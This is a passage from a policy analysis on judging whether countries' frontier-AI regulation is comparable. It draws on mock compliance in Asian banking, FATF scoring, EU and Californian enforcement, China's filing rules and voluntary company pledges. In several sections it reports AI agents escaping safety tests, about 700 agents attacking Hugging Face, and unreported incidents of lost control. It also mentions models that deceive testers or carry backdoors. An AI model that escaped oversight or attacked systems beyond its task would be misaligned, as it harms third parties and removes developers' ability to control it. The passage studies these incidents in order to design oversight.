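If a domestic firm crosses the threshold, the government can exempt it, for example through an exception for state-owned companies or research. The government can also apply the law only to models that developers sell to club members. The EU closed a similar loophole in its carbon border charge by crediting only schemes that also cover domestic sales. The loophole is more dangerous for AI, because a criminal can use a model sold only at home to attack a hospital abroad.

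A lawyer who knows the country's developers can spot a convenient threshold, an exemption or an export-only rule by reading the law closely. Even a close reading won't reveal missing staff, unused penalties or later changes.

### Mock compliance in Asian banking

After the financial crisis of 1997–98, the International Monetary Fund and rich countries pressed East Asian governments to adopt international standards for banking and accounting. Walter (2004), in *When do governments implement voluntary codes and standards?*, compared the standards these governments adopted with what their banks did. The summary of his later book, *Governing finance*, calls the result "mock" compliance.

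Bank capital, which absorbs a bank's losses, is the clearest case. The international minimum was 8 per cent of a bank's assets, weighted by risk. In early 2002, Indonesian banks reported an average of 19.3 per cent and American banks 12.4 per cent. But the rating agency Moody's gave Indonesian banks an E for financial strength, its lowest grade, and American banks a B. Moody's considered more than capital, so the mismatch alone is not proof.

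Thai Danu Bank is better evidence, because its Singaporean parent had to report the bank's finances under Singapore's rules. The bank was solvent under Thai rules, but under Singapore's it was insolvent and had about five times as many bad loans.

The two results are possible because a bank's capital depends on how much of its losses it recognises. A bank with $9 million in capital that recognises $2 million in losses still has $7 million. If it recognises $10 million, it has nothing left. Thai regulators let banks treat a renegotiated loan as healthy after three months of repayments, while American rules required six. In April 2000, Thailand relaxed its rule further and let banks reclassify some of these loans at once. A foreign reader who checked only that Thailand had adopted the 8 per cent minimum would have missed these looser loan rules.

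Walter also found that most governments moved towards allowing international accounting standards for some companies, usually those listed on foreign exchanges, and changed the rules for the rest more slowly. This is similar to having rules that apply only to exports.

Walter's explanation is that governments tend to fake compliance when a standard is expensive for companies and hard for outsiders to check. The IMF's standard for publishing economic statistics cost companies little, and anyone could look up whether a country met it. Eight of the ten major East Asian economies did. Banking rules were expensive to follow and hard to check. Strict enforcement would have closed many banks, and Walter accepts that leniency was sometimes the only workable policy. The IMF and the World Bank had their own reason to keep quiet, because announcing that a country's banks were short of capital could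 have started a bank run.

Some governments genuinely complied. Singapore and Hong Kong set a minimum bank capital ratio of 12 per cent, well above the international standard, partly to show investors they were serious. Their banks had come through the crisis in better condition and could afford it. But a later study, *Financial Regulatory Harmonization in East Asia* (Carney 2011), still found that companies and officials in the region generally feigned compliance with international corporate governance rules.

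Walter's explanation suggests that a club should look hardest at AI developers' security, where it should expect more mock compliance than on publication. Protecting a model's weights from a well-funded thief is expensive and hard to verify from abroad, while publishing a safety framework is cheap and easy for anyone to check.

### Institutions that copy the form of others

Some governments match foreign rules only on paper because they lack the ability to carry them out. In *Looking Like a State*, Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews (2012) use the term "isomorphic mimicry" for cases where organisations copy the outward form of successful ones elsewhere but cannot do the same work.

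After years of violence in the Solomon Islands, foreign donors paid millions of dollars for a modern courthouse and jail. Magistrates seldom visited, and the courthouse was used only twice in its first year while a backlog of 800 cases grew. Mozambique reformed its public finance laws so thoroughly that it outscored nearly every other African country on an international assessment. Its average grade was B on indicators of legal form but C on indicators of practice. Officials there complained that nobody had asked them what kind of system they needed.

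Pritchett and colleagues partly blame outsiders who reward countries for adopting best practice without checking whether it works. An AI club with a list of required institutions could easily do the same. A government might set up an AI safety institute because the list requires one, then find that it can't hire anyone able to test a frontier model.

The right response to weak enforcement depends on its cause. Training and shared test methods could help a regulator that lacks skilled staff, but they wouldn't get a government to enforce its rules against a national champion it is protecting. The two cases are hard to tell apart because, as Walter observes, a government that doesn't want to enforce a rule can claim that it is unable to.

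### How the Financial Action Task Force scores practice

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, scores each country's laws and their results separately. Officials from several other governments carry out the assessment, which takes more than a year.

For technical compliance, the assessors compare the country's laws, regulations and institutions with FATF's 40 recommendations. FinIntegrity describes this as largely a paper exercise. The assessors grade the country as compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant on each recommendation.

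To judge effectiveness, assessors grade the country's performance on each of 11 outcomes, such as confiscating the proceeds of crime, as high, substantial, moderate or low. This is the main purpose of their visit. According to FATF's *Mutual Evaluations*, the country has to prove that its system works, so a lack of evidence counts against it.

A country's scores for technical compliance and effectiveness can differ widely. FATF (2022) reported that, across 120 countries assessed by the end of 2021, an average of 76 per cent reached one of the top two grades for technical compliance, but only 21 per cent did for effectiveness. On anonymous shell companies, 52 per cent had adequate laws and 9 per cent applied them effectively.

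Part of this gap comes from how FATF compiled the figures. When a country passed a missing law after its assessment, FATF raised its technical grade but left its effectiveness grades as they were on the day of the report. For the recommendation on assessing risks, these upgrades raised the share of countries with good grades from just over half to 75 per cent. A fair comparison would show a smaller gap, though probably still a large one.

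FATF began a new round of assessments with a revised method. The ratings it published in May 2026 cover the first seven countries. The table shows how many grades were in the top two categories.

| Country | Technical compliance (out of 40) | Effectiveness (out of 11) |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | 40 | 6 |
| Austria | 39 | 3 |
| Latvia | 39 | 10 |
| Singapore | 38 | 7 |
| Italy | 36 | 8 |
| Serbia | 36 | 7 |
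| Belgium | 33 | 2 |
| All seven | 261 of 280 (93%) | 43 of 77 (56%) |

Austria and Latvia have the same technical total, but Latvia does well on ten outcomes and Austria on three. An adjudicator who read only their laws would have no reason to prefer one to the other. Practice can also be better than the law. Serbia's confiscation law is only partially compliant, yet the assessors found the country substantially effective at confiscating the proceeds of crime. The seven countries are too few, and too different from the earlier 120, to show whether the gap between law and practice is shrinking worldwide.

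### What listing does and how countries prepare for it

Very poor results can put a country on a public list. Under the thresholds FATF described in 2022, a country faced review if it had 20 or more technical grades in the bottom two categories, low grades on six or more outcomes, or low or moderate grades on at least nine outcomes, including at least two lows. Belgium's nine moderate grades would not meet the last condition because none of its grades is low.

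FATF keeps a grey list of countries under increased monitoring and a black list of countries with the most serious failings. Being listed affects a country mainly through banks. *FATF Mutual Evaluations*, a guide by the compliance vendor MemberCheck, explains that a country's evaluation results affect how many checks foreign banks run on its banks. Businesses there may then find international payments slower and more expensive.

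By 2022 FATF had publicly identified more than 80 jurisdictions, and by its own assessment over 60 of them had made the changes it asked for and left the process. That is an impressive record for a body that cannot fine anyone. To leave, a country must complete all or nearly all of an agreed action plan. In June 2026 FATF removed Algeria and Namibia from its list of countries under increased monitoring after successful visits, so new statutes alone were not enough.

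Countries still rush to prepare for FATF assessments. In a sample of 59 countries, nearly two-thirds had completed a risk assessment in the year before the assessors' visit, and for more than half it was their first. FATF objects that agencies had no time to act on these documents before the assessors arrived, not that the documents are fake. It also criticises many countries for a "tick box" approach to passing laws.

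The listing rules also encourage selective effort. A country with poor grades on three of six core recommendations could face review, so a government short of time has reason to fix those six and leave the others alone. Prosecutors who need convictions to show assessors can likewise choose small, simple cases. FATF found that convictions often did not match the main risks a country had identified, and that investigations of complex or cross-border cases were rare.

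Under its new procedures, FATF assesses countries every six years and gives them three years to fix key failings, according to AMLP Forum's *FATF's fifth round procedures introduce a risk-based, time-sensitive evaluation cycle*. That may be quick enough for banking, but AI developers could release several generations of models between assessments.

An AI club could copy FATF's practice of scoring laws and their effectiveness separately more easily than it could copy FATF's outcome measures. FATF's assessors can ask how much criminal money the police seized last year. The most severe AI risks have no such yearly total, so a club would have to judge effectiveness by what regulators do.

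### The EU AI Office's first four months

The best record of a regulator using a frontier AI law comes from the EU, and it is very short. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, obtain access to a model and test it, order a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a provider for breaking the rules, refusing access or giving a misleading answer. Before ordering a provider to act, it normally holds talks in which the provider can offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

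On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them, according to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026). Providers of the most powerful models had to answer extra questions about their duties on severe risks.

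The requests followed a summer of incidents in which AI agents broke out of safety tests. In the worst incident, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September a Commission spokesman said the AI Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore" and mentioned recalls as a last resort.

*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests. Under a voluntary arrangement, the process would have ended with the first set of documents.

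The investigation may still fail because of the AI Act's exemption for research. Constantin reports that lawyers think the exemption covers testing, and the agents escaped during tests. If the lawyers are right, the AI Office has strong powers over models on the market but may have few over the experiments that caused this summer's damage. An adjudicator would not have learned this from reading the list of powers or counting the requests.

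No fine, order or recall had become public by early December 2026. The EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by September, but Anthropic, at least, had offered the agency access to a Mythos model before the AI Office could demand it.

Staffing is modest. Before the new powers took effect, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. That is little more than one for each company that received a request in August. The Commission has also appointed 60 outside experts to advise on enforcement. They help with technical questions but don't add to the staff available to run investigations.

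### California's suit and the federal inquiries

California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack on 16 November 2026. The attorney general had announced an investigation in September and served a subpoena at the end of that month. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges that about 700 agents attacked the platform over roughly two and a half days. It also alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 to the public.

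California wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and surrender any profits from them. The attorney general calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. It also says it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The court has not yet ruled.

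When comparing regimes, the legal basis of a case matters as much as its outcome. The reported claims rest on California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, which apply to businesses of all kinds, and apparently not on SB 53. An adjudicator who counted only SB 53 enforcement actions could therefore miss the most important case any American state has brought against a frontier developer over loss of control.

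General laws are an imperfect substitute. The Unfair Competition Law allows a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, so California would have to prove 400 violations to reach the $1 million that SB 53 allows for a single violation. The court order could matter much more to OpenAI than the penalty.

At the federal level, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, is also relying on general powers. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations. A subpoena compels a company to answer, but it is not a finding that the company broke the law. The FTC's inquiries show that the United States can demand information from frontier developers without a federal AI law. But they depend on what a company has told its customers, so a developer that openly admitted to having poor safeguards would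 be harder to accuse of deception.

### Why a count of penalties misleads

Very different regimes can impose the same number of fines, so counting the fines in these records isn't enough to compare them. Suppose developers in one country commit 10 serious breaches a year and the regulator catches half of them. In another country they commit 100, and the regulator catches 5 per cent. Both regulators impose five fines, but five breaches go undetected in the first country and 95 in the second.

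A record with no fines is just as ambiguous. It could mean that developers comply, that nobody checks, or that the regulator finds breaches and settles them privately. For a young law, it may mean nothing. A competent regulator that fines a frontier developer once a year on average would go four months without a fine about 72 per cent of the time. The AI Office's lack of fines is therefore no evidence that it is lenient. New York's RAISE Act is not yet in force, so it cannot have an enforcement record.

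Counts of reported incidents can be incomplete. If California's figures are right, the public total of 27 covered only about a third of the incidents OpenAI knew of. A club that ranked countries by published incidents would favour those whose developers left incidents unreported, and it would discourage regulators from asking for more reports.

A government that knew the club was counting enforcement actions could also reach whatever number it needed by fining small companies every month for late paperwork, while leaving its largest developer alone.

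### Better signs of enforcement

A club can learn more from what a regulator is able to do and whom it is willing to confront than from the text of the law. Foreigners can at least partly check the regulator's staffing, inspections, demands for information and cases against domestic firms.

| Sign | How a foreign adjudicator could check it | How a government could fake it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Compare budgets with payrolls, and interview technical staff | Hire experts and give them other work |
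| Inspections | Choose a sample of case files and read them in full | Inspect minor firms, or warn developers in advance |
| Information demands | Ask developers what they received and what happened after they replied | Send questionnaires and accept any answer |
| Cases against domestic firms | Read court files and companies' reports to investors | Bring a small case against a large developer and settle it cheaply |

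Staff numbers are the easiest evidence of enforcement to obtain and the least conclusive. A regulator with no technical staff almost certainly can't supervise a frontier developer, but having a hundred doesn't mean that it does. Pritchett and colleagues give an example from India's schools, where a 1996 survey found that 48 per cent of rural teachers were absent. India then expanded school budgets and teacher hiring, but absences were again 48 per cent in preliminary results from a later survey.

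Inspection files are much better evidence, provided the adjudicator picks them, because a government will pick the ones that show its best work. The files contain commercial secrets and sometimes security weaknesses, so a government might reasonably let foreign officials read them only on its premises. If it refuses even that, the club has only the government's word that it enforces its rules.

Information demands are useful evidence because the adjudicator can check them with companies from club countries that also operate in the applicant's market. These companies can report whether the regulator ever contacted them and whether it followed up on vague answers. They may exaggerate if they compete with the applicant's developers, so the adjudicator should compare several accounts. The adjudicator should also check whether companies risk a penalty for lying to the regulator, as they do in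 the EU.

Cases against domestic firms are the most persuasive, because the government has something to lose by bringing them. California, for example, is suing a company headquartered there. The two companies in the EU's best-known investigation are American, so it provides little evidence of how the AI Office would treat a leading European company, though European companies received some of the August requests. The adjudicator could compare how a regulator treats domestic and foreign developers after similar incidents.

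Most of this evidence comes from the government under review or from companies with an interest in the result. To rely less on them, the adjudicator could list serious incidents that victims, journalists or foreign authorities made public, and ask what the regulator did about each one and how soon. For the Hugging Face attack in July, the EU could point to formal requests by October, and California to a subpoena in September and a lawsuit in November. A regulator that could show no response to several such incidents would struggle to attribute its lack of enforcement actions to good compliance.

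This method misses undiscovered incidents and provides no evidence about a country whose developers have had none. For such a country, the adjudicator could record that there is no evidence either way and grant access for a limited period, with a visit before renewal. The government would also be less tempted to relax the law after recognition, because it would have to prove its case again at renewal.

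## China's algorithm filing and generative AI rules as a test case

China is a hard case for a comparability test. Its government enforces its AI rules, but it wrote most of them to control the content that AI services produce, while a club would worry mainly about weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. China is also too advanced in AI for a club to treat it as a minor applicant. Prabhakar and colleagues cite independent assessments from mid-2026 that put leading Chinese systems about three to eight months behind the strongest closed American models.

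### What a developer has to file

A Chinese chatbot developer's main duties come from three sets of rules. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024) dates them to March 2022 for recommendation algorithms, January 2023 for deepfakes and August 2023 for generative AI. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the main regulator for all three.

The 2022 rules cover algorithms that choose what users see, such as those that order videos in a feed. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the company must file with the CAC within ten working days of launch. The company must describe the algorithm's type and uses and attach its own risk assessment.

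The 2023 rules on "deep synthesis" extend the filing requirement to tools that generate or alter text, images, voices and video. They also require labels on synthetic content and identity checks on users.

The Interim Measures for Generative AI, also from 2023, add a security assessment. In practice, before launch, the developer sends the CAC's provincial office its assessment, test questions, list of blocked keywords and an account officials can use to try the model. The provincial office passes the file to the national regulator, which publishes the names of approved services. An app that only calls an approved model usually needs a lighter local registration.

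### The tests behind the filing

TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, set out what the assessment must contain in its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025 and kept the same main pass rates. The standard is formally a recommendation, but it supports the filing process, so a developer that wants approval has good reason to follow it.

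The standard, published as Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), lists 31 risks in five groups.

| Group | Number of risks | Examples | Minimum test questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, gender or health | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, leaked trade secrets | 20 |
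| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harm to health, defamation, loss of privacy | 20 |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Inaccurate or useless medical advice | 20 |

The developer writes a bank of at least 2,000 questions designed to provoke these 31 risks. It draws at least 1,000 at random for people to check, and at least 1,000 for software to check. At least 90 per cent of the answers must be free of all the risks.

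Two further question banks test refusals. One has at least 500 questions the model should refuse, and the other has at least 500 it should answer, including questions about China's political system, history and heroic martyrs. In a sample of 300 from each, the model must refuse at least 285 from the first bank and no more than 15 from the second, so a developer can't pass by making its model refuse every question about China.

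Training data must also pass tests. A developer may not use a source if more than 5 per cent of a sample from it is illegal or "unhealthy". In a manual check of at least 4,000 items from the full training data, at least 96 per cent must pass.

A model can have a high overall pass rate and still fail every question on one risk. Suppose a bank of 2,000 questions has the minimum of 20 on leaked trade secrets. A random sample of 1,000 would include about ten of them, and a model that failed only those ten would score 99 per cent. The standard also suggests using the question bank to improve the model and then testing it again, so a high score may partly reflect training on the test. Monthly updates to the bank and the officials' own tests limit this problem, though outsiders cannot tell by how much.

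### What the rules leave out

The Interim Measures apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China, so research and internal use are exempt. If a Chinese developer's agents escaped from an internal test, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, general cybersecurity law might apply, but the filing system would not have required anyone to check the model beforehand.

A Chinese company that serves only foreign customers doesn't have to file. This leaves a gap for a club, because the checks protect Chinese users and the club's members are abroad. A developer with customers in China and abroad will have filed its domestic service, but it can run the foreign version with different filters.

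Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are the largest gap in the rules. The rules regulate services, and publishing weights is not clearly a service. The 2024 TC260 document requires Chinese providers that build on someone else's foundation model to use one that has gone through filing. It does not cover a user in another country who downloads the weights and removes the safeguards. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) describes the global adoption of Chinese open-weight models as widespread. By August 2026, the Chinese government had allowed open releases of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, according to Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models*.

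The government may soon narrow this gap. On 16 October 2026, two ministries published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies. *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the draft would restrict exports of models with 2 trillion parameters or more, or with certain world-leading capabilities. Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both exceed that size. The draft would also ban exports of the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data.

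Chinese analysts quoted in the state-run Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) stress that companies could still export "restricted" technologies if they followed the rules. *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the Beijing-based safety organisation Concordia AI, headlined its analysis "not the end of open weight".

AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad but excludes access through an API, where the model stays on the developer's servers. This exclusion fits a policy of keeping valuable technology at home better than a policy of preventing misuse, because a criminal abroad could still send questions to the model. The developer could, however, monitor and block that user.

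### The case that China oversees frontier AI

The strongest evidence that China's rules are comparable is that officials examine public AI services before launch and can block them. California's SB 53 has no such step. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) had approved 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024 and 346 by the end of March 2025, and the list has grown since. The CAC doesn't publish rejections, so the refusal rate is unknown, but an employee of a Hangzhou AI company told the Financial Times in 2024 that its model failed at first and that approval took months.

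The CAC also removes products. In June 2025 it reported that the first stage of a campaign against AI misuse had dealt with more than 3,500 apps, agents and other AI products that broke the rules. That total includes many trivial tools, such as face-swapping apps, so it is weak evidence about frontier developers. The CAC's fine of about 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) on the ride-hailing company Didi in 2022 is better evidence that it is willing to confront a powerful domestic firm, although that case concerned data protection and security, not AI.

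Hogue-Spears therefore argues in *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* that the government would need to add little to its existing rules to control a model with dangerous cyber capabilities. Mythos is Anthropic's most capable line of models, and he says no Chinese developer had yet released a model in that class.

Chinese policy documents also discuss the risks a club would care about. TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, released on 15 September 2025, refined the classification of risks and added principles for grading them, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, find that the framework shows growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. In a commentary on the CAC's website, quoted in China Daily, Wang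 Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory called the framework a "major leap". In his reading, its core objective has moved from preventing risks in general to keeping the technology under human control.

However, the framework is guidance, and its remedies can be weak. For example, it warns that open-source models make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones, but its technical remedy only recommends stronger assessment of how security flaws spread from open-source models. Sheehan and Singer call this remedy unsatisfying. TC260 published version 3.0 of the framework in September 2026.

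The binding additions are less ambitious. Since January 2026, the amended Cybersecurity Law has had a clause on AI, which *AI Safety in China #23* takes as a sign of continued policy attention. The clause commits the state to supporting AI research and infrastructure, improving ethical norms and strengthening risk monitoring and supervision, but it gives developers no specific duty to test for anything. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* reports that other rules introduced or implemented in 2026 cover agents, companion chatbots, synthetic media and labels, and that authorities have turned from writing rules to active supervision. Zhao's *China's new AI rules* summarises the July 2026 measures on ethics, agents and human-like AI as requiring AI to assist people and not harm, deceive or exploit them. The measures on agents could become relevant to loss of control,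 while those on companion chatbots mainly protect users from the product.

Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, also signed voluntary safety commitments through an industry alliance in December 2024. They promised to attack their own models to find weaknesses, protect their data and infrastructure, and be more open about safety. Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, had already signed the international Seoul commitments that May. These pledges come closer to addressing frontier safety than the filing rules do, but no regulator is known to enforce them.

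### The case that it mostly oversees content

None of the 31 risks in the national standard is about helping someone build a biological weapon or write malware, or about a model evading human control. An examiner could classify instructions for making a pathogen as terrorism or harm to health, but the standard doesn't require any questions on the subject, so a developer that wrote none could still score 100 per cent.

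The 2024 TC260 document mentioned these dangers in one sentence. It told providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, replicate itself or modify itself, and to pay attention to malware and to biological and chemical weapons. The document attached no question, pass rate or required test to that sentence, and the sentence is missing from the main requirements and risk list of the 2025 standard. The 2025 standard added other security duties, such as regular checks for hidden backdoors in models.

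The same emphasis came up at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* finds that Chinese authorities still focus more on information security and politically sensitive content than on catastrophic misuse or loss of control. It also finds that leading Chinese developers generally treat safety as a matter of compliance rather than an independent research priority. If so, it is crucial which tests officials require, because few developers will go far beyond them. Several people at the conference blamed American chip restrictions for leaving developers with less computing power for testing. They had an interest in saying so, but the argument is plausible, and it implies that a club that withholds chips could reduce safety testing in the countries it excludes.

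Chinese experts have proposed stricter testing. In the same report as its readiness assessment, the World Internet Conference, whose main forum the CAC organises, recommends testing systems for dangerous capabilities before deployment where the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. It also recommends setting thresholds in advance and having a way to shut the system down. The CAC's standard requires none of these measures. Meanwhile, a state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority, according to *AI Safety in China #24*.

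Outsiders also can't check the results. The CAC lists the services it has approved, but it doesn't publish their scores, the officials' own test questions or the reasons for rejections. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, which translated the 2025 standard, doubts that regulators can enforce the standard's stricter parts when competition is fierce and models change fast.

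The CAC and the office of the Communist Party's cyberspace commission are in effect one organisation with two names. *Local detours on a narrow path*, a critique of a proposal for an international AI treaty, argues that regulatory independence "isn't really an aspiration" in China's political system. If the leadership wanted a model released for strategic reasons, the CAC could hardly refuse.

The Didi fine suggests that the CAC has some independence from companies, though this doesn't make it independent of the government. Still, Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek helped draft the 2025 technical standard. Such participation is normal for technical standards, and Chun and colleagues describe Chinese AI rules generally as the product of bargaining among officials, academics, companies and think tanks.

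### China against the seven duties

The table applies the seven duties for frontier developers to China's binding rules and the standard behind the filing.

| Duty | What China requires | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | No binding duty to set out severe risks and responses, only guidance and company pledges | Unmet |
| Risk assessment | An assessment of public services before launch, mainly of content | Partly met |
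| Mitigation | Data filtering, refusals, monitoring and retraining, mainly against harmful content | Partly met |
| Publication | Services disclose their limitations, but no framework or test results | Unmet |
| Incident reporting | Operators report serious cybersecurity incidents, but no rule specifically covers loss of control | Partly met |
| Security of weights | Security audits and separate environments for training and use, but no specific duty to protect weights | Partly met |
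| Whistleblower protection | Public complaint channels; protection for developers' employees not established | Unknown |

China fully meets none of the seven, so a club that required all of them would exclude it. Several "partly met" verdicts are debatable. On incident reporting, for example, national rules in force since November 2025 give most network operators at most four hours to report a serious cybersecurity incident, compared with 72 hours under New York's RAISE Act. That duty might well apply if an AI agent broke into another company's network, but probably not if a model deceived its testers without damaging any network.

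China's mark for risk assessment depends on how much a club values procedure. China requires an assessment before launch and lets officials repeat it, which is more than California does. But if the club defines the duty as assessing severe risks, China's mark should fall to "unmet", because a developer can complete the assessment without considering any severe risk.

### Power to intervene

The result changes if the club asks which governments could stop a dangerous model, whatever they currently test for.

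| Power | China | California under SB 53 | EU under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold approval before public launch | Yes | No | No general approval stage |
| Take a model off the market | Yes, as a public service | No | Yes |
| Stop risky internal use | Not established | No | Doubtful, because of the research exemption |
| Recover published weights | No | No | No |

California meets all seven duties, but SB 53 gives it no power to keep a model off the market. The state would have to ask a court to intervene under another law, as it has done in its case against OpenAI. China meets none of the duties in full but has the strongest control over public launches. A club's preference between the two will therefore depend on whether it considers only duties or only power over launches.

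Hogue-Spears' argument is about power, and it is weakest on whether China's existing checks would work for other risks. Questions about pathogens would be easy to add to the question bank, but testing whether a model could help an amateur requires biologists, realistic tasks and attempts to get around the model's refusals. Officials who are good at spotting forbidden political content may have none of the skills needed for such a test. In February 2025, China set up the China AI Safety and Development Association, which describes itself as a counterpart to the foreign AI safety institutes, but that June the Carnegie Endowment found little public information about it.

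Regulators also need to be able to act in time. The CAC can shut down a chatbot within hours, but if the developer has already published the weights, copies will remain on computers worldwide. An export licence requirement could block the release, provided officials knew that the model was dangerous. An opinion article in The Straits Times, *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), reads the October draft as a signal that the government can cut off the supply of open models, though it isn't doing so now. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* likewise expects support for open models to continue, possibly with stricter treatment for riskier ones.

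A club should therefore record separately that China can stop a public launch and that its rules don't require the tests officials would need to know when to do so. The club should still count those tests as missing, but China's filing system is a reason to negotiate for them, because a government that already runs one could add a test for biological or cyber risks much faster than a government that has to build the system first.

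### Would US federal rules pass a Chinese test?

The table compares China's filing rules with US federal law, as if China led its own club and based the entry test on those rules. It leaves out state laws such as SB 53.

| Chinese requirement | US federal position | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment and filing before public launch | Voluntary commitments only | Unmet |
| Screening of training data | No general duty | Unmet |
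| Refusal of prohibited political content | No duty, and the constitution protects most political speech | Unmet |
| Labels on AI-generated content | No general duty | Unmet |
| Removal of unlawful content | Platforms must remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-made ones, within 48 hours of a valid request | Partly met |
| Power to restrict a model | Used in June 2026, but with no standing approval process | Partly met |

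The United States would fail, and it could not pass on political content without changing its constitution. Federal policy relies heavily on voluntary tools, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk management framework. The last row is the best American answer. In June 2026, as Hogue-Spears describes, the federal government restricted Anthropic's Mythos 5 and also turned its attention to OpenAI's GPT-5.6. It intervened without a law like China's, but a single intervention is much weaker evidence than a process that every public service must go through.

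An American negotiator could also appeal to a clause in China's own rules. The 2024 TC260 document lets a provider use measures that differ from the official ones if it explains them in detail and proves that they achieve the same safety effect, which is a comparability test for companies. The negotiator might argue that American chatbots already refuse most requests for discriminatory or violent content, but a Chinese adjudicator could fairly reject this argument because no federal rule requires the refusals. A Western club should likewise reject an argument based on Chinese companies' voluntary pledges.

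In practice, China doesn't give credit for compliance with foreign AI rules. A foreign company that serves the Chinese public has to follow the Interim Measures, and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) can have the service blocked if it doesn't.

A fairer test for both countries would leave out political content and keep the dangers that both governments have named. China's commerce ministry justified the October draft partly by the need to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. Chan also reports progress on a mechanism for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. But even on a test limited to severe risks, the United States would probably score below China on the seven duties if state laws didn't count, because its binding rules for frontier developers come from the states.

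## Voluntary company commitments as evidence of a regime

If a club refused to count state laws, a US negotiator would probably point to American companies' voluntary commitments. Leading developers have signed four sets of safety commitments since 2023, two of them in the autumn of 2026. The EU gives no credit at its border for a voluntary carbon payment. An AI club has more reason to give credit for voluntary action, because a developer that tests its model voluntarily has still tested it, but the club also needs to know whether the developer will test its next model.

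### What the companies promised

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in 2024. The companies promised to attack their own models to find dangerous capabilities, share information about risks, protect unreleased weights and publish their models' limitations. Other commitments were much looser, such as supporting work on society's greatest challenges. The companies said they would keep all eight commitments until regulations covered the same issues.

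In the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the February 2025 AI summit in Paris. Each framework had to define thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. This promise is stricter than California's SB 53, which has no such rule, but each company sets its own thresholds.

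President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026) describes a text of under 400 words with four substantive points. The companies promised "robust internal controls" on cyber, biological and chemical risks, and said they would stop their AI from hacking other systems "in unintended ways". Internal teams and an outside auditor or evaluator would oversee this. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it provides no way to hold a company liable for breaching it.

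The accord originally had no dates, but the White House published some on 3 December. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form a team that monitors model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet the December deadline for hiring an auditor by signing a contract with one.

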